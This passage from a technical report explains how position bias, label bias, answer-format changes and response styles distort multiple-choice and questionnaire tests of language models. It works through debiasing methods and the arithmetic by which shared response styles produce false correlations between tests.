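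Position seems to matter most in long lists. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models up to 160 options, and most models favoured the early ones. The researchers then reversed the numbering so that the list began with the highest number. The models still favoured the options near the top, which rules out a preference for low numbers as the main cause.

### How PriDe estimates a lean and divides it out

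Testers don't always need to know what causes a lean in order to correct for it. Zheng and colleagues proposed a method called PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation". It assumes that the probability a model gives to a letter comes from multiplying two quantities and scaling the results to add up to 1:

observed probability of a letter ∝ prior for that letter × belief in the option beside it

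The prior is how strongly the model favours a letter before the content of the options has any effect. The belief is how strongly it favours the option itself. Suppose a model has priors of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% for A, B, C and D, and beliefs of 30%, 10%, 20% and 40% for options W, X, Y and Z. The testers don't know these numbers. They can only present the options in four orders, so that each option appears beside each letter once, and record the probability the model gives each letter.

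| Options beside A, B, C, D | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, X, Y, Z | 52.2% | 13.0% | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| X, Y, Z, W | 19.0% | 28.6% | 38.1% | 14.3% |
| Y, Z, W, X | 29.6% | 44.4% | 22.2% | 3.7% |
| Z, W, X, Y | 55.2% | 31.0% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Geometric mean | 35.7% | 26.8% | 17.9% | 8.9% |
| Scaled to add up to 100% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

In the original order, the model answers A, which is W, although its belief in Z is stronger. To recover the prior, the testers take the geometric mean of each column (the fourth root of the product of its four numbers) and scale the means to add up to 100%. Each option appears once in each column, so the beliefs affect all four means equally and the scaling cancels them out. Dividing the first row by the prior gives 1.30, 0.43, 0.87 and 1.74. Scaled the same way, these become the model's beliefs, 30%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and its answer changes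 from W to Z.

Asking 100 questions in four orders each takes 400 queries. PriDe reorders only a small sample of the questions, averages the priors it finds there and divides the option probabilities for the remaining questions by that average. With a sample of 5%, it needs 115 queries. This works because a model's bias is moderately similar across subjects. GPT-3.5, for example, tended to favour C and B on all three benchmarks. Priors from one field also reduced the bias in others, though accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the fields were very different. PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence.

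All four orders in the table keep A first and D last, so PriDe's prior combines the bias towards a letter with the bias towards its position. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and treat it as an advantage, since the method removes both biases without having to separate them. PriDe also assumes that the probability a model would give an option without these biases stays the same wherever the option appears. If a model processes the first option more thoroughly than the third, dividing by a fixed prior won't fully correct for the difference.

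The method also requires the probabilities of the letters, which companies that offer models over the internet rarely provide, according to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values. Zheng and colleagues estimated them for GPT-3.5 by sampling 100 answers to a question, which is expensive. Otherwise testers have to present the options in several orders and average the answers.

In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried to train models not to favor an option for its position or letter. They showed models each question with its options in five orders. A model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for matching its most common answer across the five orders. The training substantially reduced the bias on seven benchmarks. The main reward requires a known correct answer, so the method would be hard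 to apply directly to questions about values.

### Census questions, where a model has no right answer

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey, on topics such as sex, education, health insurance and income. Other researchers had been using surveys to find out which groups of people a model resembles. The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and a later version of the paper also included Llama 3.

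The researchers used normalised entropy to measure how evenly each model spread its probability across the answer letters. Normalised entropy is 1 when all answers are equally probable and 0 when all the probability is on one answer. A 90/10 split between two answers gives 0.47. Among Americans, entropy varies greatly by question. Answers about sex split almost evenly, whereas most people answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. Each model's entropy was similar across questions, and entropy rose steadily with model size. The researchers therefore suspected that something other than the questions' content was producing the answers.

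They then presented each question with its answers in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders when there were too many, while the letters stayed in alphabetical order. For a model m and a question q with k options, they defined A-bias as:

A-bias = P(m chooses "A" on q, averaged over all orders) − 1/k

If a model chose by content alone, it would choose "A" with probability 1/k on a question with k options, averaged over all orders of the answers, because each answer is labeled "A" in an equal share of the orders. A model that always chooses "A" has an A-bias of 0.5 on a two-option question and 0.75 on a four-option one. Every model showed substantial A-bias. The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, some of which gave almost all their probability to one letter.

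"A" was always first in this experiment, so A-bias as defined here includes any preference for the first option. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore tested five families of models without instruction tuning, including GPT-2 and the first LLaMA, with the letters and positions of the options randomised separately. They used 3,000 combinations for each model and question. Position bias and label bias were both statistically significant on most questions. Label bias was more common, and the preference for "A" was usually stronger than the preference for the first option, especially in small models. In larger models, position bias weakened more than label bias, which persisted at every size.

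The label "A" may be attractive to models because so many English sentences begin with the word "A". In a test of this idea, small models switched to favouring "I", which begins sentences even more often, when it replaced "B" as a label. When the labels were R, S, N, L and other letters closer to one another in frequency, label bias became somewhat less common, but position bias increased substantially. Without an attractive letter, models seem to choose by position instead. This may also explain why the shuffling experiments disagree, since the amount of position bias they find depends on the labels they use.

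After averaging over all orders, the models without instruction tuning gave almost perfectly uniform answers, with a normalised entropy near 1 on every question. This is not evidence of a balanced view, because averaging removed the models' bias towards a letter or position and left little else in their answers. For example, a model that puts 90% on "A" in either order gives 90% to "male" in one order and 90% to "female" in the other. The average is 50/50, the same as for a model with no such bias and no opinion.

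Instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests, changed this only in part. The tuned models had about as much A-bias as the untuned ones. But once the researchers averaged over the orders of the options, the tuned models' answers varied much more from question to question, so the content did have some influence. Tuning clearly brought the answers closer to those Americans gave in the census only in the larger models. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to a uniform spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

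This matters for research that compares models with groups of people. A model that chooses each option about equally often will look most like the group whose answers are most evenly spread. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the census data and in large surveys of American and international opinion. An earlier study reported that models without instruction tuning were most aligned with moderates and people on low incomes. In the surveys it used, these were the political and income groups whose answers were closest to random.

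### Newer models on questions with right answers

The lean is now much smaller on exam questions. Li, Li and colleagues (*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, 2026) gave eight models MMLU questions with the correct answer fixed at A, then at B, C and D. They report the gap between each model's highest and lowest accuracy over the four slots. The models either answered directly or reasoned step by step first, and they saw either no solved examples or five. None of them used the long reasoning mode that many recent models have. The table gives the gaps for English, in percentage points.

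| Model | Direct, no examples | Direct, five examples | Step by step, no examples | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
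| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The smallest model that Li and colleagues tested was clearly the most biased, but bias was only loosely related to size among the others. They conclude that larger models have less bias, yet with direct answers and no examples, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 had nearly twice the gap of the 8-billion one. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had a more consistent effect, reducing the gap without examples in six of the eight models and leaving GPT-5.2's unchanged. In the 2023 experiments, the same request lowered GPT-3.5's recall spread on MMLU only from 5.5 to 4.5. Solved examples could widen the gap greatly; in the smallest model it reached 57 points.

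Results in English also make the models look better than they are. The next table shows the gaps in other languages when the models reasoned step by step without examples.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
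| Qwen3 32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Only DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of less than 4 points between its highest and lowest scores in all five languages. The gap was 21 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese and 30 points for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 in Arabic. The non-English tests used about 1,400 questions per slot, and the gap can never be negative, so differences of a point or two mean little.

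Models that reason at length before answering did best. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a smaller gap with its reasoning mode on than with it off, and DeepSeek-V4 had almost no gap. Li and colleagues describe such models as nearly immune to position bias, but they tested only these two in that mode. They also changed the correct answer's letter and position together, so the experiment doesn't separate position bias from label bias.

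Easy questions can hide position bias. *Bits or permutations?* cites Tamba's test of four commercial models, which could detect the bias only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models got nearly everything right in any order, so there were too few errors to reveal a bias.

Harder questions still reveal a position bias. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked recent models to compare an original machine-learning study design with a version that contained a planted flaw. Many models changed their choice when the two designs swapped places, and Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that showed this effect most clearly. When Opus 4.6 chose correctly, its explanation identified the flaw 92% of the time, so it was not just guessing. Several models also reasoned for longer and reported less confidence when the original came second, even on pairs they judged correctly in both orders.

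*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested the effects of letters and order separately in recent models, while studying how their verdicts change during a conversation. The letter assigned to a verdict had no effect. Listing a verdict first made the models about 2 percentage points more likely to choose it in their opening answers. GPT-5 mini was the exception in later answers, where it favoured the first-listed option by 16 points when it restated its verdict in its own words and the last-listed option by 23 points when it answered yes or no. Applying a correction for one of these formats to the other would have increased this model's bias.

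PriDe's equation shows why the lean stays small on questions with right answers, such as those in MMLU. The imaginary model from before favours "A" over "D" by four to one. If it is 97% sure of the option beside "D" and gives each of the others 1%, it still answers "D" with a probability of about 92%. If it finds all four options equally good, its answer depends only on the lean, so it answers "A" 40% of the time and "D" 10%. Questions about preferences are often of this second kind. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found order effects in every model it tested on four-option opinion questions. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), step-by-step reasoning did not remove position bias from four small models' economic choices.

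## How far do small changes of format move a model's answers?

Testers must also choose which end of a rating scale comes first, whether the model answers with a number or in words, and how to lay out the prompt. None of these choices should affect the answer. On recent models, reversing a five-point scale changes roughly 10 to 20% of ratings, though some of those would have changed on a second run anyway. Changing the layout has moved benchmark scores by tens of percentage points in some models and hardly at all in others. Large shifts can make tests of different traits agree, but only if the format shifts the model's answers in a consistent direction.

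### Noise or a response style?

If a format moves each answer up or down one point at random, most of the shifts cancel out over 25 items, and a model's average typically moves by 1/√25 = 0.2 points. Each of the four imaginary models in this table has the same true score on both tests, so the tests would correlate perfectly without the format effect.

| Model | True score on both tests | Shift in test 1 | Shift in test 2 | Scores |
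|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 3.6 and 3.6 |
| Q | 3.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 3.2 and 3.2 |
| R | 2.6 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 2.8 and 2.4 |
| S | 2.6 | −0.2 | +0.2 | 2.4 and 2.8 |

The random shifts lower the correlation from 1 to 0.80. In the next table the shifts are just as large, but each model's score shifts the same way in both tests. This could happen if the format made some models favour high numbers and others low ones, and a high number always meant more of the trait. The two traits are unrelated, so the correlation should be 0.

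| Model | True scores | Shift in both tests | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.4 and 3.4 | +0.2 | 3.6 and 3.6 |
| Q | 3.4 and 2.6 | −0.2 | 3.2 and 2.4 |
| R | 2.6 and 3.4 | −0.2 | 2.4 and 3.2 |
| S | 2.6 and 2.6 | +0.2 | 2.8 and 2.8 |

The correlation rises to 0.20 because the format effect acts as a response style in this example. Lengthening the test to 100 items would shrink random shifts to about 0.1 points and bring the correlation in the first example back up to 0.94, but the false correlation in the second would stay at 0.20. If the format raised all four models' scores by the same amount, the correlation wouldn't change.

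Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for how errors of this kind add up. The two terms that matter here are:

error variance = (variance of the overall shift) / V + (variance of the item-by-item shifts) / (N × V)

N is the number of items and V the number of versions of the prompt. In the examples, the overall shift has a variance of 0.04 and the item-by-item shifts have a variance of 1. With 25 items and one version, each term equals 0.04. With 100 items, the second term falls to 0.01 but the first does not change, so only more versions of the prompt can reduce the first term. *GYROval* cites an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose one option slot up to 92% of the time. They could remove the bias only by averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt.

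Repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal either kind of error. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that a prompt's effects stay the same from run to run, so agreement between runs shows only that the model is reliable with that prompt. To tell noise from a response style, researchers need to record which way each model's answers move and compare those directions across at least two tests.

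### Reversing the scale or answering in words

The first test of this kind for personality questionnaires was option-order symmetry, which checks whether a model gives the same answers when the options are reversed. In 2023, *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* applied it to five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. The models judged about 1,000 statements about themselves on a scale from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate", once in each order. No model passed when the options had letters. GPT-NeoX, for example, scored 3.38 for openness in the original order and 2.62 in the reversed order. The two scores add up to 6, as they would if the model kept choosing the same letters after their meanings were reversed.

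GPT-NeoX chose "very accurate" for 99% of the statements in the original order. Its score still looked ordinary next to the human average of 3.44, because recoding turned that answer into a 5 on forward-keyed items and a 1 on reverse-keyed ones.

Without letters, the models passed the option-order symmetry test, but only because each gave nearly every statement the same answer wherever that answer stood in the list. Four of the five always chose "very accurate", even when the researchers left the statement blank. The test can therefore detect position bias and label bias, but a model that agrees with everything passes easily. Correcting for the answers to blank statements made the models' choices more varied, and they failed the test again.

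*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that a 2024 follow-up by Gupta and colleagues found different personality profiles depending on whether the options were labelled with letters or numbers and which end of the scale came first. Psychologists would call this poor parallel-forms reliability, meaning that two versions of a test that should be interchangeable give different scores.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, measured such shifts in five larger models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They used 180 questions from international opinion surveys, each with a four-point scale, and made two changes of format:

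- **Direction:** "How important is religion in your life?" came with "1 = Very important" in one version and "1 = Not at all important" in the other.
- **Type of answer:** The model had to reply either with the number of an option or with its exact text.

They turned off random sampling, asked each question three times and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. A model that answers "2" to both versions of the religion question has moved from "rather important" to "not very important", a shift of 0.33. For comparison, the standard deviation across the 15 countries in the surveys was 0.114, or about a third of a step on the four-point scale. All five models changed their answers significantly, and the shifts were often larger than 0.114.

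This comparison shows that a change of format can alter which country a model seems to resemble. It doesn't show that the models are more erratic than a person, because national averages differ much less than individual people do. The number of points on the scale also mattered in their other experiments, especially when it determined whether indifference was an available answer.

The results do not show whether these shifts are noise or a response style. Khan and colleagues define the size of the effect as the difference between a model's average answers in the two formats. Opposite shifts would cancel out, so a large difference would suggest that most answers moved the same way. But they also describe the measure as the average size of the shifts, and in that case opposite shifts would not cancel. They report only absolute values, so readers can't tell whether two models moved in the same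 direction, and they didn't check whether a model's shift carried over to a second test.

Newer models are still sensitive to the direction of a scale. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, had ten models rate 200 film reviews from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and then again with the numbers reversed. Each prompt included 25 solved examples, whose numbers the researchers reversed too. They also ran the original prompt twice to see how many ratings would change without the reversal. The table gives the share of ratings that changed when random sampling was on.

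| Model | Same prompt twice | Scale reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.0% | 16.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.5% | 13.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13.0% | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16.0% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 13.5% | 15.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.5% | 9.5% |

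Reversing the scale changed significantly more ratings than repeating the prompt did in the first six models, but not in the last four. With random sampling off, reversal changed between 8.5% and 19.5% of ratings across the ten models. Wang and colleagues attribute all of those changes to the reversal. That is probably too strong, since Messing cites evidence that accuracy can vary between identical runs even without sampling. Their measure also counts a move from 4 to 5 the same as a move from 5 to 4, and they leave it to future work to test whether ratings shift more in one direction.

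Scales with fewer points gave steadier answers. Wang and colleagues found that in the smaller Qwen3 8B, the share of answers that changed was 16 to 17 percentage points lower on two- or three-point scales than on a five-point scale. A two-point scale gives a model fewer ways to change its answer, but any change reverses it.

A change of format can push people's answers in a consistent direction. According to *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), people choose more positive answers on a seven-point scale numbered −3 to +3 than on one numbered 1 to 7.

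### Separators and wrappers

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the solved examples in a prompt. They tried 30 separators, including the line break, the comma and the hash sign. The table gives the accuracy of five models on MMLU.

| Model | Best separator | Worst separator | Average of all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
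| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0% (line break) | 33.7% (&) | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.0% (!) | 41.5% (#) | 49.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (@) | 33.0% (?) | 69.3% |

The gaps range from 16 to 46 percentage points, and the 23% in the paper's summary is about the gap for Qwen2.5. Su and colleagues could make any of the models they ranked come first by choosing the separator. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter one but about as sensitive to the separator.

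These gaps compare the best of 30 characters with the worst, so a single bad character can produce a large gap. GPT-4o's scores had a standard deviation of 8.8 points, which makes its score of 33% with a question mark an extreme outlier. On ARC-Challenge, the gaps for the four open models were only 2 to 10 points.

The separator seems to affect how a model processes the examples. When Llama 3.1 8B had to look up an entry in a list, it gave 25% more weight to the right entry if the examples were separated by line breaks rather than spaces. Telling Qwen2.5 which separator to expect raised its average score on MMLU by 14 points. Questionnaires usually present items without solved examples, so this problem matters less for them.

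A wrapper is the text around a question that specifies how to lay out the answer. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, tested four models on seven benchmarks with five wrappers. They asked for a bare answer, an answer in JSON (a standard data format), labelled fields, labelled fields between start and end markers, or reasoning followed by an answer. The index is defined for each model and benchmark as:

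Format Sensitivity Index = highest accuracy across wrappers − lowest accuracy across wrappers

A model that gets 80%, 78%, 75%, 70% and 5% right has an index of 0.75, nearly all of it due to one wrapper. Mehta calculated the same kind of range for the share of answers the scoring program could read.

| Model | Format Sensitivity Index | Range in readable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.763 | 0.969 |
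| Gemma 2 9B | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.024 | 0.003 |

Longer wrappers make longer prompts, and prompt length could itself affect accuracy. Mehta therefore added blank space until all the prompts for a benchmark had the same number of characters. Models don't split blank space into tokens evenly, so the token counts still differed, typically by 4.1%. Prompt length doesn't explain the effect, since the average index was 0.391 over all the prompts and 0.394 over those whose token counts were within 5% of each other.

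Unreadable answers explain most of Phi-4's index of 0.763. When asked for JSON, Phi-4 usually began its answer with a code-block marker, which the instructions had forbidden. The scoring program could read only 2.8% of its answers and marked the rest wrong. The index is therefore weak evidence of how the wrapper affected Phi-4's choice between the options.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that scoring methods have exaggerated the effects of prompts in general. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates and compared the usual automatic scoring with scoring by another language model, which could recognise a right answer in an unexpected form. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 28 points with the usual scoring and 0.5 with the language model's. The average correlation between rankings of the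 four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

The improvement was smaller on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, where the correlation between rankings reached only 0.50. Human raters found that one model was consistently right or consistently wrong under all 12 templates on only 52% of these questions, compared with 86% on ARC-Challenge. Better scoring removes much of the apparent sensitivity to format, but the template still affects answers when the model is unsure.

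Changing the wording has less effect when the answer format stays fixed. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and the wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score.

Changes of layout affect a model's answers more on questions about values than on questions with right answers. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared three tests of knowledge with three tests of values and opinions, using models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. For each question, they calculated the share of prompt versions that produced the model's most common answer.

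| Change to the prompt | Knowledge | Values and opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| Different labels for the options | 82.7% | 77.1% |
| Separators, spacing, capitals and wrappers | 87.3% | 74.3% |
| Order of the options | 48.5% | 32.8% |

Replacing words with synonyms hardly affected consistency on questions about values or knowledge, while changing the layout lowered it by 13 points more on values than on knowledge. But a model has a consistency of 70% whether it answers "agree" in seven layouts and "disagree" in three, or the reverse. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish a model that varies at random from one that a particular layout always pushes towards "agree". Comparing the direction of the changes across the three tests of values would distinguish these cases.

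## How can one response style make unrelated tests agree?

A response style can make unrelated tests agree if models differ in the style and it moves their scores on both tests in the same direction. Suppose some models tend to agree with statements and others tend to disagree. Every test where agreeing raises the score will then rank the first group above the second, whether the statements are about self-preservation or a taste for gambling. This can even make two traits look closely linked when models high on one are usually low on the other.

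### From a single answer to a test score

The derivation starts from Meyer and colleagues' equation for a single answer, with midpoint m, keying k, trait level θ, response style b and random noise ε:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

On a forward-keyed item, k is +1 and the midpoints cancel, so the answer is θ + b + ε. On a reverse-keyed item, k is −1 and the answer is 2m − θ + b + ε. Recoding subtracts that answer from 2m (6 on a five-point scale), which gives θ − b − ε.

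A test score is the average of the recoded answers. The style raises the forward-keyed answers by b and lowers the recoded reverse-keyed ones by b, so its overall effect is b times the difference between the two shares of items. That difference is the keying imbalance, c:

test score = θ + c × b + noise

A hypothetical model with a trait level of 2 and a style of +1 answers 2 + 1 = 3 to forward-keyed items and 6 − 2 + 1 = 5 to reverse-keyed ones. Recoding turns the 5 into a 1. On a test with fifteen forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed items, the model scores (15 × 3 + 5 × 1) / 20 = 2.5, which is half a point too high and matches the formula for an imbalance of 0.5. The same model would score 3 on an all-forward test, 2 on a balanced one and 1 on an all-reverse one.

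The equation can give answers beyond the ends of the scale. For a model with a trait level of 4 and a style of +2, it gives 6 on a forward-keyed item, but the model can only answer 5. The model's recoded answer to a reverse-keyed item is 2, so its score on a balanced test is 3.5 instead of 4. The equation is therefore less accurate for models with extreme styles.

### From one test to two

Covariance measures how far two scores rise and fall together across models. Multiplying out the formulas for two test scores gives one term for the two traits, one for the style's effect on both tests, and two mixed terms that pair a trait with the style. Meyer and colleagues assume that trait and style vary independently, which makes the mixed terms zero. If the noise in the two tests is also independent, this leaves:

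cov(score 1, score 2) = cov(θ1, θ2) + c1 × c2 × var(b)

The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two scores' standard deviations. Without noise, the variance of each score is var(θ) + c² × var(b).

Suppose the variance is 0.85 for the style and 0.15 for each trait, close to the shares that Meyer and colleagues estimated for models on a personality questionnaire. Two tests of unrelated traits each have a quarter of their items reversed, so both have an imbalance of 0.5. The covariance of their scores is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.2125, and each score has a variance of 0.15 + 0.2125 = 0.3625. The correlation is therefore 0.2125 / 0.3625, or about 0.59. The table shows other combinations, including traits whose true correlation is −0.5.

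| Test 1 | Test 2 | Correlation if the traits are unrelated | Correlation if the traits correlate at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forward | All forward | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| All forward | A quarter reversed | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| A quarter reversed | A quarter reversed | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| All forward | Balanced | 0 | −0.19 |
| Balanced | Balanced | 0 | −0.50 |
| All forward | All reverse | −0.85 | −0.93 |

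In the top row of the last column, the traits contribute −0.5 × 0.15 = −0.075 to the covariance and the style contributes 0.85. Researchers would report a strong positive correlation between two traits that are in fact negatively correlated. Reversing a quarter of the items still leaves the correlation positive.

A moderate imbalance can also hide a real relationship. With thirteen forward-keyed and seven reverse-keyed items in each test, c is 0.3 and the style contributes 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.0765. This nearly cancels the −0.075 from the traits, so the tests correlate at about 0.01.

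If the style is unrelated to the traits, balancing one of the tests is enough to remove the false correlation, because it makes c1 × c2 zero. But the style still adds variance to the other test, so a true correlation of −0.5 shrinks to −0.19. If the style correlates with the trait that the balanced test measures, at 0.3 for example, an all-forward test of something else will still correlate with the balanced test at about 0.28. Balancing both tests removes this correlation too.

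Random noise has little effect on the false correlation. If each answer has a noise variance of 1 and each test has twenty items, the noise adds 0.05 to the variance of each score, and the correlation between two all-forward tests of unrelated traits falls from 0.85 to 0.81. Longer tests would bring the false correlation back towards 0.85.

### Tests with A and B as answers

The same formula works for a choice between "A" and "B" if "A" counts as 1 and "B" as 0, which makes the midpoint 0.5. The trait level is then the probability that an unbiased model picks the option that matches the trait, and b is how much a bias towards "A" raises the probability of picking "A". An item is forward-keyed if "A" is the option that matches the trait, and c is the share of forward-keyed items minus the share of items where "B" matches the trait.

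Suppose two models have no preference between the options, but one picks "A" 70% of the time and the other picks it 30% of the time. "A" matches the trait on eighteen of a test's twenty items, so c is 0.8. The first model's expected score is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66%, and the second's is 34%. On a second test with the same imbalance, their expected scores would again be 66% and 34%, even if its questions were unrelated to the first test's. If "A" matched the trait on only two items of the second test, the models' expected scores would swap, and the tests would seem to measure opposing traits. The same calculation applies if the models differ in how often they pick the first option.

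Assigning the letters at random reduces the imbalance but may not remove it. If researchers toss a coin for each of twenty items, the split will be 13 to 7 or more uneven about 26% of the time. If they then give every model the same version, the same imbalance applies to all of them. With the ratio of style to trait variance from the earlier example, two unrelated tests that both have an imbalance of 0.3 correlate at 0.34, or at −0.34 if the imbalances have opposite signs. Drawing new letters for each model and each test turns the accidental imbalance into noise. Researchers can remove it by putting the trait-matching option under each letter equally often.

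This also affects comparisons with people. In one of Meyer and colleagues' lottery tasks, people saw the options in random order on each trial, while the models saw them in a fixed order. The share of reversed problems therefore differed between people and models.

### Styles that tests share only in part

A model's lean on a rating scale may differ from its lean on a choice between two letters. If b1 and b2 are the styles on the two tests and ρ is the correlation between them across models, the formula becomes:

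cov(score 1, score 2) = cov(θ1, θ2) + c1 × c2 × ρ × sd(b1) × sd(b2)

With the earlier variances, all-forward tests of unrelated traits correlate at 0.85 if the styles are identical, at 0.43 if the styles correlate at 0.5, and at 0 if the styles are unrelated. If models that favour "agree" on one test tend to favour the low-scoring option on the other, ρ is negative, and so is the false correlation between the tests.

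Unrelated response styles can hide agreement between tests. Suppose two all-forward tests measure almost the same goal, with a true correlation of 0.9, but use different formats whose styles are unrelated. The tests correlate at only 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135, because most of the variation in each test comes from its own response style. Researchers could wrongly conclude that the models have no consistent goal.

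A bias that is identical in all models has no variance, so it adds nothing to the covariance and only moves every score by c × b. If twenty neutral models all have a style of +0.8, their average is 3.8 on any all-forward test, and a researcher who compares averages with the midpoint might conclude that models want to stay switched on and enjoy gambling. The tests would agree only in that both give high scores, which is the only kind of agreement a researcher can find by testing a single model.

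### Why a high alpha does not rule out a style

The covariance formula also applies to two items in the same test. After recoding, the covariance is var(θ) + var(b) for two items with the same keying and var(θ) − var(b) for two with opposite keying. In an all-forward test, every pair has the same keying, so alpha depends on trait and style variance only through their sum. The table gives alpha for ten-item tests in which trait and style variance sum to 1 and each answer also has a noise variance of 1.

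| Trait variance | Style variance | Alpha, all-forward test | Alpha, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 | −1.11 |

Alpha is 0.91 on the all-forward test whether the answers reflect a trait, a habit or a mixture, but the balanced test distinguishes the three cases. Ten balanced items form 25 pairs with opposite keying and 20 with the same keying, so a pure response style makes the average correlation negative. This explains how alpha could fall below zero on one of the behavioural tasks that Meyer and colleagues studied.

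Researchers sometimes use alpha to estimate how strongly two tests would correlate without random error, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two alphas. This correction can't remove a false correlation, because alpha includes the style's effect as reliable variance. If two all-forward tests correlate at 0.77 only because of the style, and each has an alpha of 0.91, the correction raises the correlation to about 0.85.

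### Common method variance

Psychologists call this problem common method variance. *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research* (Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2003) defines method variance as variance that comes from how researchers measure something instead of from the thing they want to measure. Its sources include acquiescence, social desirability, the respondent's mood and a wish to appear consistent.

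They use a formula by Joseph Cote and Ronald Buckley that has the same structure as the one for partly shared styles:

observed correlation = (trait correlation × √(t1 × t2)) + (method correlation × √(m1 × m2))

For each test, t is the share of variance that comes from the trait, and m is the share that comes from the method. If two all-forward tests measure unrelated traits but share the same style, with t = 0.15 and m = 0.85, the formula again gives 0.85. The keying imbalances don't appear in the formula, but they affect m and determine whether the method effects on the two scores have the same sign.

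Cote and Buckley estimated these quantities for people from 70 studies. In measures of attitudes, the trait accounted for 29.8% of the variance and the method for 40.7%, and the methods correlated at 0.556. Measures of two unrelated attitudes would then correlate at 0.23, and measures of two perfectly correlated attitudes at only 0.52. Method effects raise the observed correlation when the methods correlate more strongly than the measures would without those effects, and lower it when the methods correlate less strongly.

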